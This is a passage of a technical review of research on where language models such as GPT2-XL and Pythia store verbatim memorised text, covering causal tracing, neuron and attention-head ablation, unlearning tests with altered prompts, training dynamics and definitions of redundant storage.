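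They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, completes correctly, and located each fact with causal tracing. In their example, a model continues "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" at a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the tokens of the subject, the Space Needle, lowers that probability to 0.001. Causal tracing runs the noisy prompt again but restores the feed-forward outputs of a few neighbouring layers to their values from the run without noise. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that this restores, and a large effect means that those layers carry information about the fact.

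Next they overwrote each fact with a false one using ROME, a method that changes the output weights of one feed-forward layer. They measured success as the rise in the false answer's probability, divided by the largest possible rise. If a fact could only be changed where it is stored, edits should work best in layers with a large tracing effect. At layer 6, ROME's usual target, the correlation between edit success and tracing effect was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

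These last figures are weaker evidence against tracing than they seem. ROME's average success was above 96% in every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so most of the variation probably comes from the difference between the last layer and the rest, which leaves little for tracing to explain. But they also tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing the fact. In those tests, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, leaving plenty for tracing to explain, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

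They suggest that an edit in one layer can override what the model has accumulated in others. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They don't conclude that causal tracing is wrong. It measures where information about a fact travels during a run, not where an edit works best.

Chang and colleagues respond by using only ablation, which sets activations to zero. An edit can write new content into almost any layer and override the old answer. Ablation adds no new content, so it is much harder to delete a sequence by ablating the wrong neurons. It is still possible, because ablation in the bottom layer damages a poem along with all other memorised text. The deletion test therefore also has to measure what happens to other sequences.

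Later work on facts mostly fits this picture. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) found in controlled experiments that modifying located parameters does not reliably remove knowledge. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) comes closer to the reasoning behind the deletion test. It located vectors that encode particular concepts and found that ablating them removed the associated knowledge, while existing unlearning methods barely altered them. The kind of localisation also seems to matter. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025) compared components that strongly affect the output with the feed-forward layers where the model looks a fact up, and found that the resulting edits differed starkly in how well they worked. Hase and colleagues' result is therefore a reason for caution about causal tracing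 in particular, and it does not show that localisation can never guide an edit.

### Ablating neurons for text memorised in training

For the deletion test, Chang and colleagues sampled 102,400 training sequences for each Pythia model and looked for those where the model, given the first 32 tokens, reproduced the next 48. They required at least 90% of the suffix tokens to be correct and a Levenshtein distance of at most 20 characters. After dropping repetitive suffixes and near-duplicates, they kept 505 sequences per model. The same search in public text found fewer than ten sequences for GPT2-XL, so they collected its 105 by hand from likely candidates such as famous poems. They excluded each model's five tuning sequences from the test set.

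They ablate the top 0.1% or 0.5% of neurons in every layer except the bottom one. In GPT2-XL, which has 6,400 neurons per layer, the smaller set has

$$0.001 \times 6{,}400 \times 47 \approx 301$$

neurons, and the larger has about 1,500. In Pythia-6.9B, 0.5% comes to about 2,540 neurons. Accuracy is the percentage of suffix tokens that the model ranks first when it receives the true preceding tokens, so one mistake doesn't throw off everything after it. The first number in each cell below is the fall in accuracy on the target sequence, in percentage points, and the second is the average fall on all the other memorised sequences.

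| Method | GPT2-XL, 0.1% ablated | GPT2-XL, 0.5% ablated | Pythia-6.9B, 0.1% ablated | Pythia-6.9B, 0.5% ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 34.6 / 2.4 | 57.1 / 4.8 | 29.2 / 3.8 | 57.7 / 14.7 |
| Slimming | 30.5 / 3.5 | 57.8 / 6.4 | 24.1 / 4.2 | 48.7 / 11.3 |
| Zero-Out | 29.8 / 3.1 | 46.1 / 4.8 | not run | not run |
| Integrated gradients | 25.8 / 2.2 | 40.8 / 3.4 | 16.9 / 2.3 | 32.3 / 4.9 |
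| Activations | 14.8 / 3.0 | 29.5 / 4.7 | 11.5 / 2.5 | 26.8 / 8.1 |
| Random choice | 0.2 / 0.2 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.2 / 0.2 |

The contrast with random neurons is the strongest evidence in the study. Ablating 2,540 random neurons lowers Pythia-6.9B's score on the target sequence by 0.2 points, while ablating those selected by Hard Concrete lowers it by 57.7. The located neurons clearly do something for that sequence that most neurons don't.

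Pythia-6.9B's accuracy on the target tokens starts at 99.7% and is still about 42% after the ablation. Most of that 42% could be ordinary prediction rather than surviving memory, because a model also predicts many tokens of unmemorised text, as Eichin and colleagues' comparison sequences showed. A baseline from similar unmemorised text would have helped to separate the two, but the deletion test has none.

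The average drop of 14.7 points understates the damage to other sequences. In a suffix of 48 tokens, it means about seven wrong tokens, and a single one is enough to end verbatim recall. Even the 3.8-point drop from the smaller located set means nearly two. The loss may fall mainly on a few related sequences, but a researcher trying to remove one licence text this way should expect to lose some others. General language ability suffers much less. On randomly sampled text, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rises by 0.52 from about 15.2.

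Hard Concrete erases the most but looks less selective than integrated gradients, partly because the two are compared at the same number of neurons. In Pythia-6.9B, Hard Concrete at 0.1% of neurons damages the target roughly as much as integrated gradients at 0.5% (29.2 points against 32.3), and damages other sequences slightly less (3.8 against 4.9). The same comparison in Pythia-2.8B favours integrated gradients, which takes 30.3 points off the target and 2.1 off other sequences, against 29.0 and 3.7 for Hard Concrete. So neither method is clearly more selective when the damage to the target is about equal.

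Zero-Out's results are the most informative about how neurons combine. If the effect of ablating a group were the sum of the single-neuron effects that Zero-Out measures, its top neurons would raise the loss more than any other selection of the same size per layer. Yet in Pythia-2.8B, ablating its top 0.5% lowers accuracy on the target by 25.9 points, while ablating Hard Concrete's selection lowers it by 53.2. Accuracy and loss are different measures, but that difference is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Chang and colleagues conclude that single-neuron effects do not reliably predict joint ones.

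### No separate result for pi

GPT2-XL's memorised sequences include digits of pi, in a mixed category of 23 that also has the US Bill of Rights and an internet meme. Chang and colleagues report no separate result for pi. Their tables average over all test sequences, and they don't identify the five sequences they used for tuning, so pi may not be in the test set. They also publish a matrix showing how ablating the neurons for each test sequence affects each of the others, but they don't mention pi when discussing it. The documentation for their code repository points to the sequences and the scripts for each method, but gives no results for individual sequences.

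The average fall of 57.1 points therefore can't substitute for a result on pi. Such a result would help with the problem of the remaining 42%. Context gives almost no help in guessing pi's next digits, so any accuracy well above chance after an ablation would be evidence of surviving memory. The experiment is small, and the public code should make it easy to run.

### Addresses, poems and signs of the zodiac

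Ablating the neurons located for one sequence tends to damage recall of similar sequences. When Chang and colleagues ablate the neurons that Hard Concrete selects for one mailing address, accuracy on other addresses also drops substantially. The same happens among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. One small group of neurons matters for both the order of the zodiac signs and the order of the planets.

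The methods may be too crude to separate the neurons for one address from those for another. Or the model may use shared neurons for related texts, in which case no method could separate them completely. The researchers leave this open. They did find several web pages that collect famous lines from different poems and books, so these texts may have appeared side by side in GPT2-XL's training data, which could lead the model to store them together.

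All the methods confuse much the same sequences. This is some evidence that the sequences share neurons, since methods that score neurons so differently would be unlikely to make the same mistakes by chance. But those neurons might hold the text of several addresses, or they might only handle what addresses have in common, such as a postcode following the name of a state. In the second case, ablating them would also make the model worse at writing an address it has never seen. The deletion test can't distinguish these cases because its comparison set contains only memorised sequences. Adding matched unmemorised addresses and verse would have helped.

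Whether this pattern counts as a failure depends on the purpose. It may suit someone who wants to remove all of a company's contact details, since several are lost at once. But it is a problem for the claim that a located set of neurons holds one particular sequence.

### One layer or many

Chang and colleagues also tested whether a memory sits mainly in one layer. In GPT2-XL, they ablated the roughly 300 neurons in a single layer that scored highest by integrated gradients, and repeated this for each layer. Ablating the same number of neurons spread over 47 layers erased far more of the target sequence than ablating them in almost any single layer. The exception was the bottom layer, where ablation also badly damaged other sequences.

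With Zero-Out and Activations, the researchers also removed five times as many neurons from the single layer, or 23.5% of that layer. Removing the 300 spread-out neurons still did more damage, except when the single layer was one of the bottom layers. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that one layer holds the whole text and the others merely pass it on, because removing the most important quarter of that layer should then do severe damage. The researchers infer that each layer contributes through a small number of neurons.

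The comparison somewhat favours spreading the neurons across layers, because six neurons per layer are the best six in each, whereas a set of 300 from one layer includes many that hardly matter. Later layers can also make up for damage in a single layer more easily than for damage everywhere. The experiment left out the two mask methods, which would need new masks trained for each layer. The result is good evidence against a single storage layer, but it doesn't show whether the layers supply different parts of the sequence or several versions of the same part.

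### Recall also needs attention heads

Following earlier work, Chang and colleagues assume that memorised text is stored in feed-forward neurons, so they search only those. The injection test can't show whether this assumption causes problems, because the researchers put the sentence into feed-forward layers themselves. In the deletion test, attention heads could contribute much of the model's recall of a sequence, but the search would never locate them.

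Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, switched off heads in the same three models. They trained an on-off gate for every head to keep as few heads as possible while predicting Wikipedia text as well as before. They did not use memorised sequences in the training. In GPT2-XL, the gates removed 729 of 1,200 heads. The full model could reproduce 5,540 sequences exactly from a 32-token prefix, and the reduced model could reproduce 473 of them. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text improved from 10.08 to 9.16. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 374 of the 1,024 heads cut the number of sequences the model could reproduce from 20,000 to 3,500.

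Exact recall therefore depends on heads that a model can do without when predicting Wikipedia text, but this doesn't show that the heads store anything. Removing 61% of the heads disrupts the model far more broadly than ablating 0.5% of neurons, and almost any broad disruption will reduce the number of sequences recited, since one wrong token ends a recitation. Removing the same number of heads at random left even fewer sequences, 330, but also severely damaged the model's general predictions, with a perplexity of 146.82. That count needs checking, because the paper lists the same figures for a second experiment in which only 558 heads were removed. The study does establish that a set of feed-forward neurons can't fully explain how GPT2-XL recites a text.

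### Replacing an activation with something other than zero

Both Zero-Out and the deletion test set activations to zero, and zero may be an unusual value for a neuron. Replacing an activation $h_j$ with a value $c$ changes the layer's output by

$$-(h_j - c)\,v_j .$$

Suppose a neuron's activation averages 2.0 across all kinds of text and 2.3 on the digits of pi. With $c = 0$, ablation removes the full $2.3\,v_j$. Most of that is a constant contribution that later layers rely on, so removing it can disrupt them whether or not the neuron helps recall pi. With $c = 2.0$, ablation removes only the extra $0.3\,v_j$ that the neuron contributes on pi.

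The second choice is mean ablation, where $c$ is the neuron's average over some reference text. In resample ablation, $c$ is the neuron's activation on a different input. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) argues for both because they keep the network closer to its usual range and delete only information that varies across the reference text. According to *The Hydra Effect* (2023), resampling is probably the most principled option because every replacement is a set of activations the network really produces. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) instead sets $c$ to the constant that least harms the model's predictions, so any remaining damage is more likely to come from lost information.

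Experiments disagree on whether setting units to zero does more damage than setting them to their mean. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found zero ablation too aggressive, since more components had to be kept for the reduced model to work well. But *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that zero ablation did significantly less damage than mean ablation in image-recognition networks.

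*Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) compared ablation methods by applying each to a random half of the attention neurons in several models and measuring how often the top prediction was correct. For Mistral 7B, accuracy fell from 60.1% to 49.7% with mean ablation, to 48.0% with zero ablation, and to between 18% and 27% with three kinds of resampling. The resampled values came from random or generated text, and each one adds misleading information as well as removing the original. Resampling from a well-matched text should reduce accuracy less, but the results show that even realistic replacement values can reduce it a lot.

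This is probably not enough to overturn the deletion test. In Mistral, zero and mean ablation differed by less than two points even with half the attention neurons ablated, and zeroing random feed-forward neurons in Pythia-6.9B had almost no effect. But random neurons are a weak control because many of them are barely active. The neurons picked by the Activations method are a better control because they write the largest vectors. Zeroing them lowered Pythia-6.9B's score on the target by 26.8 points, less than half the drop from zeroing Hard Concrete's neurons. So the size of the removed activations is unlikely to account for Hard Concrete's whole effect.

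The figures for other sequences are more open to doubt. If a located set includes neurons that are active on nearly all text, zeroing them shifts the model's state everywhere, and some of the 14.7-point loss could come from that shift rather than from shared memories. The shift wouldn't explain why addresses are affected most when the target is an address, since it should harm poems about as much. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try mean ablation. For pi, the mean could sensibly be taken over other long strings of digits. Mean ablation would then keep what the neurons contribute to writing digits in general and remove only what varies from one string to another, including anything specific to pi.

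## How layers, attention heads and trigger tokens take part in recall

Chang and colleagues searched only feed-forward neurons, which get all their information about earlier tokens from attention heads. As the model recites a passage, more and more of those earlier tokens are its own output. Researchers have interfered with this process at many points, from the tokens of the prefix to the last few layers.

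### Early layers choose the word

An early study, *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms* (Haviv, Cohen and colleagues, 2023), used idioms to follow recall from layer to layer. Each idiom had only one correct last word, as in "crying over spilt milk", where a model that hadn't memorised the phrase might just as well predict "wine". The study excluded idioms of fewer than four words and those whose last word other models could guess from a fragment, which left 814. GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, completed 364 of them correctly, and the study counted these as memorised.

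Haviv and colleagues converted the model's vector into next-token probabilities after every layer, and not only after the last:

$$p^{\ell} = \mathrm{softmax}(E h^{\ell}) .$$

The vector after layer $\ell$ is $h^{\ell}$, and $E$ is the matrix that gives each token in the vocabulary a score. Applying $E$ to $h^{\ell}$ gives a provisional prediction at each layer. For memorised idioms, the right word started at an average rank of about 6,000 and rose almost to the top while its probability was still close to zero. Its probability then climbed steeply to more than 0.6. For short pieces of Wikipedia text, the probability ended at about 0.2, and the two phases were much less distinct.

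The researchers then switched off all but the ten most influential neurons in up to three neighbouring layers at a time. In the lowest layers, this often changed the predicted word. The effect fell sharply over the first ten layers, and in the upper layers the model mostly became less confident. The researchers infer that early layers store and retrieve memorised text. The model went through the same two phases when it correctly completed factual statements, so the pattern is not specific to verbatim recall.

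This is better evidence about retrieval than about storage. Ablating the first layer changed the prediction for every idiom tested, but the test covered only memorised idioms, and the same ablation might well ruin any prediction. The provisional rankings are also limited, because a word that ranks low after layer 5 may already be present in a form that $E$ can't decode.

### Rare words in the prefix

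Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) studied whole passages rather than single words in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*. They used GPT-Neo 125M, a small model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, and collected 442 passages for which the model, given the first 50 tokens, recites the next 50. They replaced the prefix tokens one at a time with random ones. In one passage, changing the word "email", about 20 tokens before the end of the prefix, shortened the correct continuation by 45 tokens. But on average, changing a token disrupted memorised passages less than the model's continuations of other text, so most recitations don't depend on a single word.

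They computed gradients of the loss on each passage to find the weights involved. Memorised passages had smaller gradients overall, since the model already predicts them well, but a larger share of the gradient was in the lower layers. Fine-tuning only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients removed the passages at least as well as fine-tuning all the weights, while fine-tuning a random 0.1% did not work. Head 2 in layer 1, counting both from zero, stood out. When the model produces the first token of the suffix, this head attends mostly to the rarest tokens in the prefix. The correlation between a token's frequency and the attention it gets from this head is −0.97.

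Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model may compute a signature of a passage from its rare words and use that to look up the rest. This remains a hypothesis, because large gradients and a striking attention pattern don't show that recitation needs the head, and activation patching, which they also tried, pointed to other components. It is also unclear how such a signature would work for pi, where the prefix consists of groups like "159" and "265" that appear in many other numbers.

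### Adding new passages during training

*Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yang and Potts, 2024) compares a model trained on the memorised text with the same model trained without it, which neither of the studies above could do. The researchers continued training from one Pythia checkpoint twice on the same data, except that in one run they swapped in new passages at regular intervals. The other run produced the control model. The 100 passages, of 256 tokens each, came from documents that appeared after the cut-off of Pythia's training data. A second set contained the same passages with their tokens shuffled.

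One exposure was not enough for verbatim recall. After a passage appeared once in a batch of 128 sequences, the 6.9-billion-parameter model could recite at most about 12 tokens of it, or 5 if the passage was shuffled. Pythia was actually trained on batches of 1,024 sequences, and a single occurrence has less effect in a larger batch.

When passages were repeated, later checkpoints memorised longer stretches than earlier ones, and the 2.8-billion-parameter model memorised more than the 160-million-parameter one after half as many repetitions. Shuffled passages were usually harder to memorise. Both results suggest that a model stores only what it cannot already predict, so a better model has less to store per passage. The digits of pi probably behave more like shuffled text.

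Huang and colleagues also froze parts of the smallest model while it learned the passages. With its attention heads frozen and each passage appearing once in every 10,000 examples, the model could still recite 40 tokens on average, about 80% as many as with nothing frozen. They conclude that memorisation strictly requires changes to the feed-forward layers, while the model can largely reuse attention patterns from ordinary training. When passages appeared only once in 50,000 examples, training either part alone failed. The comparison slightly favours the feed-forward layers because they hold 35% of this model's weights, against 17% for attention. The experiment also shows where a model can store new text when parts of it are frozen, which may not be where it would store the text otherwise.

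### Which recited tokens depend on the prefix

If the prefix set off a recitation as a whole, every token of the suffix should depend on the model's state at the prefix. Huang and colleagues tested this by replacing the vector at one prefix token and one layer with the vector from a random text. Let $p_l$ be the share of replacements at location $l$ after which the model still outputs the memorised token. The dependency of the suffix's $t$-th token on the prefix is then

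$$d_t = 1 - \min_{l} p_l .$$

(The paper prints a maximum here, but its statement that the first token always scores 1 holds only for the minimum.) A score near 1 means that at least one location in the prefix is essential.

Many recited tokens had no such location. In the first sentence of *Harry Potter*, which ends "thank you very much", the word "thank" depended on the prefix but "you" did not. The share of tokens that depended on the prefix fell as the recitation went on. Those that did not depend on it often followed from grammar, such as an object after its verb or a closing bracket after an opening one. In shuffled passages, which have no grammar, tokens depended on more of the prefix, especially its rarer tokens.

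The dependencies also reached into the middle layers, where the vectors encode something more abstract than the identity of a token. This fits the behaviour of the 6.9-billion-parameter model, which continues the *Harry Potter* sentence correctly even if the prompt replaces "Mr and Mrs Dursley" with "The Dursley family", or Privet Drive with Oak Street. But the changes it tolerates follow no simple rule. If the prompt puts the Kingsleys at Privet Drive, the model departs from the book and describes the proud parents of a baby boy.

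Huang and colleagues take these results to mean that a model memorises some tokens and fills in the rest by ordinary prediction. That is surely right for "thank you", but the test doesn't rule out another explanation for other text. When a model recites pi, the first nineteen digits may be enough to prompt the twentieth. The twentieth digit would then not depend on the original prefix, although the model would still be recalling it from storage. The test also replaces only one location at a time, so it misses any dependency that either of two locations can satisfy.

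### Moving internal states into a model that never saw the text

In a further test, Huang and colleagues ran both 160-million-parameter models on the same prefix and copied internal states from the model that had memorised the passage into the control. They used about 2,000 tokens from 120 recited sequences, but left out the roughly one quarter that the control already predicted correctly without help, because predicting those required no memory of the passage.

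When Huang and colleagues copied the last layer's vector into the control, the control produced the memorised next token 85% of the time. This mainly confirms that the two models' states are compatible, because that vector almost entirely determines the output. No copied state made the control recite four or more tokens in a row. Huang and colleagues take this to suggest that the memorised information is spread over many tokens. The same result would also occur if the content were stored in the weights and the model retrieved it again at every step, because the control has to process each new token with weights that never learned the passage.

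To see which layers had changed, they compared three ways of intervening at layer $i$. For a feed-forward layer, they copied its output from the memorising model ($p_{\text{out}}$), or copied only its input and let the control's own weights do the computation ($p_{\text{in}}$), or did neither and copied just the surrounding states ($p_{\text{none}}$). Each $p$ is the rate at which the control then produces the memorised token, and the ratio

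$$R_i = \frac{p_{\text{in}} - p_{\text{none}}}{p_{\text{out}} - p_{\text{none}}}$$

is the share of the layer's effect that the control's weights can reproduce. They did the same for attention. Most layers scored above 0.5. The exceptions were feed-forward layers 1 and 3 and the attention in layers 1 and 4, at around 0.3, so the lower layers again seem to have changed most.

The two models differ only in their weights, and only because one was trained on the added passages, so whatever lets that model recite them must lie in that difference. The paper therefore goes somewhat too far in concluding that its findings challenge the idea that verbatim memory stems from specific weights. The results do show that recitation relies heavily on mechanisms the control also has, which makes the difference hard to isolate and remove.

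### Prompts that bring back deleted text

Huang and colleagues argued that researchers should test the removal of a passage with other prompts as well as its original prefix, because many prompts can lead to the same internal state. They tried three removal methods on passages that GPT-Neo 125M recites. Gradient ascent trains the model to make the passage less likely. Sparse fine-tuning does the same but updates only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients, as Stoehr and colleagues did. Neuron pruning, a method taken from Chang and colleagues' code, ablates 0.1% of neurons.

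They then tried about 1,000 altered prompts for each passage. Shifted prompts start later in the text or run up to 20 tokens into the suffix, and reworded prompts replace a word or number with a similar one. The table gives the average number of tokens recited, out of 50, using the best altered prompt for each passage.

| Removal method | Original prompt | Shifted prompts | Reworded prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
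| Gradient ascent | 19 | 35 | 31 |
| Sparse fine-tuning | 23 | 36 | 34 |
| Neuron pruning | 4 | 14 | 11 |

For gradient ascent and sparse fine-tuning, the altered prompts raised the share of passages that the models reproduced in full from 22% to 56%. Neuron pruning held up better, but the pruned model often answered altered prompts with repetitive text, so part of the method's apparent success comes from damage to the model.

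The best of 1,000 prompts will nearly always beat a single prompt, and a prompt that runs into the suffix contains part of the answer. The averages therefore overstate how much memory survived, and individual cases are more convincing. After gradient ascent, the model got a long hexadecimal code wrong when given the original prompt, but it produced all 56 remaining digits when the prompt's first five characters were left out. These digits can't be guessed, so the model had kept them and lost only one way of reaching them. Similarly, the pruned model failed to continue a Shakespeare sonnet from its first three lines, but finished the passage correctly when the prompt included a few more lines.

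### Bypassing attention in the upper layers

So far the evidence points mostly to lower layers. In *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025) reached a different conclusion by disabling attention one layer at a time. They made every position in that layer attend only to itself, so the layer still ran but could not bring in information from earlier tokens. They tested six GPT-Neo and Pythia models, with 1.3 to 12 billion parameters, on 15,000 memorised passages for each model family.

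Disabling attention in a single early layer usually made the model produce gibberish. Disabling it in a single layer in the last quarter of the model considerably reduced exact recitation and barely changed scores on reasoning and language benchmarks. Disabling a single layer's attention had less effect in larger models. Disabling attention throughout any one quarter of the layers brought exact recitation close to zero, and benchmark scores fell least when it was the last quarter.

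They support this with a bound on how far the intervention can move a layer's output:

$$\lVert v_{\text{IA}} - v \rVert \le (1 + \lVert W \rVert)\, M\, (1 - \alpha) + \lVert \epsilon_{\text{IA}} - \epsilon \rVert .$$

The vectors $v$ and $v_{\text{IA}}$ are the outputs with normal and with disabled attention. $\alpha$ is the last token's normal attention to itself, and $M$ is the largest distance between its vector and any other token's. $W$ is a linear approximation of the feed-forward layer, with errors $\epsilon$ and $\epsilon_{\text{IA}}$. Each later layer can enlarge the difference between the two outputs, so the effect of an early intervention has more layers in which to grow. Because this is only an upper limit, it allows early interventions to do more harm but doesn't show that they must.

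Menta and colleagues found that attention in deeper layers is necessary for exact recitation but mostly unnecessary for the benchmarks. This doesn't establish their conclusion that it is primarily responsible for memorisation, because disabling an early layer also ends recitation, along with the model's other abilities. Some of the difference between recitation and benchmark results comes from how they are scored, since a single error ends an exact match, while a slightly less confident model can still pick the right answer to a multiple-choice question. Allowing for that, the result fits well with the two phases Haviv and colleagues describe. If the upper layers mainly raise the probability of a token that already ranks first, weakening them will occasionally let another token overtake it, which is enough to prevent an exact match over a long suffix.

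### Starting a recitation and continuing one

In *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) asked whether a model uses the same parts to start a recitation as to continue one. They took 4,047 Wikipedia passages that GPT-Neo 125M recites and shortened each prompt until the model's output departed from the memorised text. For one prompt about a South Korean fencer, the memorised text continues with a full stop, but the model predicts "who".

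Their test of starting pairs this prompt with a similar sentence about a sprinter, after which the model does predict the full stop. They copy activations from one sentence to the other along connections between heads and feed-forward layers, and look for the smallest set of connections that changes the prediction as much as copying along all of them. In the test of continuing, the two prompts differ only in their last token, which is the memorised token in one and the token to which the model gives a higher probability in the other.

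For starting a recitation, 141 connections (0.43% of the total) were enough, and for continuing one, 14 were enough. The starting circuit also worked on the continuing test, where it cut accuracy on memorised tokens from 97% to 13%, the same drop as copying everything. The continuing circuit achieved only 41% of the full effect on the starting test. Lasy and colleagues infer that whatever starts a recitation can also keep it going, but not the reverse.

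The 14 connections may have little to do with memory. In the continuing test, the two prompts differ only in their last token. In one example, the memorised path goes from "weightlifter." to "He", while the other goes from "weightlifter who" to "competed". Any competent English language model would make these predictions, so the circuit may simply pass on which token came last. Lasy and colleagues were also suspicious of the circuit's size. The starting circuit is less compact than it looks, because they needed at least 1,923 connections when they measured success by the memorised token's own score instead of its lead over the rival token. Both circuits failed when the researchers replaced activations with zeros or averages, which suggests that they depend heavily on the particular pairs of sentences.

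Lasy and colleagues compare their results with those of Stoehr and colleagues, who found memorised passages hard to corrupt, and suggest that a compact trigger circuit controls when the model recites, while the text is spread through the model. Their circuits support this only weakly, but the distinction is useful, and a later experiment on Pythia supports it much more clearly.

### How training writes and overwrites memorised text

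Eichin and colleagues measure how much a training update $u$ influences a sequence's loss, using the accumulated gradient $\Phi$. This influence splits into three factors:

$$-\Phi \cdot u = -\lVert \Phi \rVert \, \lVert u \rVert \cos(\Phi, u) .$$

The length of $\Phi$ measures how sensitive the sequence is to weight changes, the length of $u$ is the size of the update, and the cosine is their alignment. The model learns the sequence when the alignment is positive, because the update lowers the loss, and partly forgets it when the alignment is negative, because the loss rises. If the alignment is zero, the weights change without affecting the sequence.

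Sensitivity and update size followed similar courses for memorised and other text, but alignment was higher for memorised text. When Eichin and colleagues inserted a sequence into a simulated training step, the update's alignment with that sequence was 0.3 to 0.4 for frequently repeated, recited texts, about 0.25 for the rarer recollected texts, and about 0.18 for text the finished model can't recite. So an exposure moves the model more directly towards some sequences than others.

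Updates from other training data began to overwrite recited texts early. Their alignment with these texts was negative from step 256 onwards and kept falling until the end of training. Weight decay, which continually shrinks all weights slightly, also contributed to the forgetting. Each new copy of a recited text therefore repairs damage done since the last one. For recollected texts, the alignment with other data stayed near zero. Forgetting was weaker in larger models, which may partly explain why they memorise more.

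Memorised sequences were most sensitive to changes in the lower layers of Pythia-1B, and their self-alignment was highest there. The forgetting of recited texts was concentrated in layers 0 to 3. Among types of layer, self-alignment was highest in the feed-forward layers, where it was about twice as high for memorised text as for text the model never memorised. Attention weights also differed clearly between the two kinds of text.

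These measures help predict memorisation. At step 10,000, a simple classifier using only the loss predicted with 84.4% accuracy which of 128 sequences the finished Pythia-1B would recite. Adding the alignment, sensitivity and update-size measures raised the accuracy to 90.6%. In Pythia-6.9B the gain was larger, from 77.3% to 88.3%. However, the simulated updates leave out the optimiser's momentum, which could bias the results.

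### Zeroing the most influential weights

Eichin and colleagues then added up each weight's influence on 64 memorised sequences and set the most influential weights to zero. They left out the token embeddings, where ablation harmed memorised and ordinary text equally. Using influences from only the first 2,000 steps of training, they brought the number of recited sequences close to zero by removing what they call the "top-0.0002" parameters of Pythia-1B. The main text speaks of percentages at this point, but the appendix makes clear that these numbers are fractions. The set is therefore 0.02% of the weights,

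$$0.0002 \times 10^9 = 200{,}000$$

at most, and not 2,000. With influences from later in training, a tenth as many weights were enough. The smaller ablations raised the loss on control text by less than 0.1, and the researchers found similarly effective sets in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

This intervention is far more selective than Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro's removal of hundreds of heads. But Eichin and colleagues chose the weights using the same 64 sequences on which they tested them, and chose them for all 64 at once. The experiment shows that a small set of weights is necessary for reciting these texts, but it can't show that any particular weight belongs to a particular text. Most of the selected weights were in attention layers, even though self-alignment was highest in the feed-forward layers, so the researchers then tested individual heads.

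After head 0 in layer 0 of Pythia-1B was zeroed, the model could reproduce only six of the 64 sequences, five of them recited texts and one a recollected text. Zeroing most of the other heads tested had little effect. Single heads were similarly important in smaller models, but the same search found no such head in models with 1.4 billion parameters or more.

### Access and storage

Ablation doesn't show that head 0 holds all those texts, because removing a part stops the recitation whether the part is needed for storage or for access. A part is needed for storage if its weights help determine which token comes next in the particular passage, and for access if the model needs it to reach content that other weights hold.

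The evidence here suggests that the head helps the model access memorised text rather than storing it. The sequences were unrelated, yet the loss of this one head stopped recall of nearly all of them, including texts with very different training histories. The head is in layer 0, so it receives only the embeddings of individual tokens and has no earlier layer to recognise phrases for it. It seems unlikely to hold dozens of long continuations, but it could easily supply the information about preceding tokens that later layers need to recognise a passage. Huang and colleagues' frozen-attention experiment also supports this view, since that model learned to recite new passages without any change to its heads.

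Zeroing the head may have ended some recitations by making the model worse in general, rather than by removing a mechanism specific to memorised text. It raised the loss on control text by about 0.25, a 28% rise in perplexity, so the head also matters for ordinary prediction. Verbatim recall is also a fragile measure. This objection applies less to the ablation of scattered weights, which did less harm to control text.

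Eichin and colleagues suggest that larger models use a more refined and replicated mechanism instead of the single head. If so, such a model would have several routes to the same text. An experimenter who ablates one route and sees the model still recite the text could easily mistake this for evidence that the model stores several copies.

The distinction between access and content also applies to the neurons that Chang and colleagues located. A neuron's input weights are part of the access and its output weights are part of the content, so ablating it removes some of both. For pi, one could switch off the located neurons and prompt the model from many different points in the digits. If the model can continue the sequence from some of them, the ablation mainly blocked a route to the content. If it fails from all of them, the content may be gone, or every route may need those neurons, as seems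 to be the case with head 0. To tell which, one would have to check whether the model can still recite other memorised digits, such as those of *e*. If it lost only pi, that would be much better evidence that the neurons stored the content than if it lost both.

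## What redundant storage means and how to detect it

If a model still recites pi after an ablation, it may store the digits redundantly, but researchers use "redundant" for at least four arrangements, which have different consequences for removing text. In duplicate storage, two or more separate sets of neurons can each produce the recall alone. In distributed storage, many neurons each contribute to the recall, and if together they contribute more than it needs, the model can lose a few of them and still recite the text. Shared neurons help recall several texts, whether or not any of those texts has a backup. In self-repair, later parts of the network change their output after an ablation and make up for some of the loss.

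A model can combine these arrangements. It could hold two copies of a poem, each spread over hundreds of neurons that are also used for other poems. It could also have a backup for one token of a passage but none for the next, in which case a small ablation would still end verbatim recall. The examples below therefore cover one predicted token at a time.

### Sufficient sets and removal sets

Let $N$ be the neurons under study. The rest of the network runs as usual. A subset $S$ is sufficient if the right token still ranks first when all other neurons in $N$ are off. A subset $D$ is a removal set if the right token no longer ranks first when the neurons in $D$ are off and the rest of $N$ is on.

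A removal set must contain at least one member of every sufficient set. Suppose $D$ had no member in common with some sufficient set $S$. Ablating $D$ would leave all of $S$ on, the model would still produce the token, and $D$ would not be a removal set after all. If there are $m$ sufficient sets that have no neurons in common, $D$ needs a different neuron for each, so

$$|D| \ge m .$$

*Node-independent elementary signaling modes* (2016) proposes a similar count for the signalling networks inside cells, measuring a network's redundancy by the number of working pathways that have no components in common.

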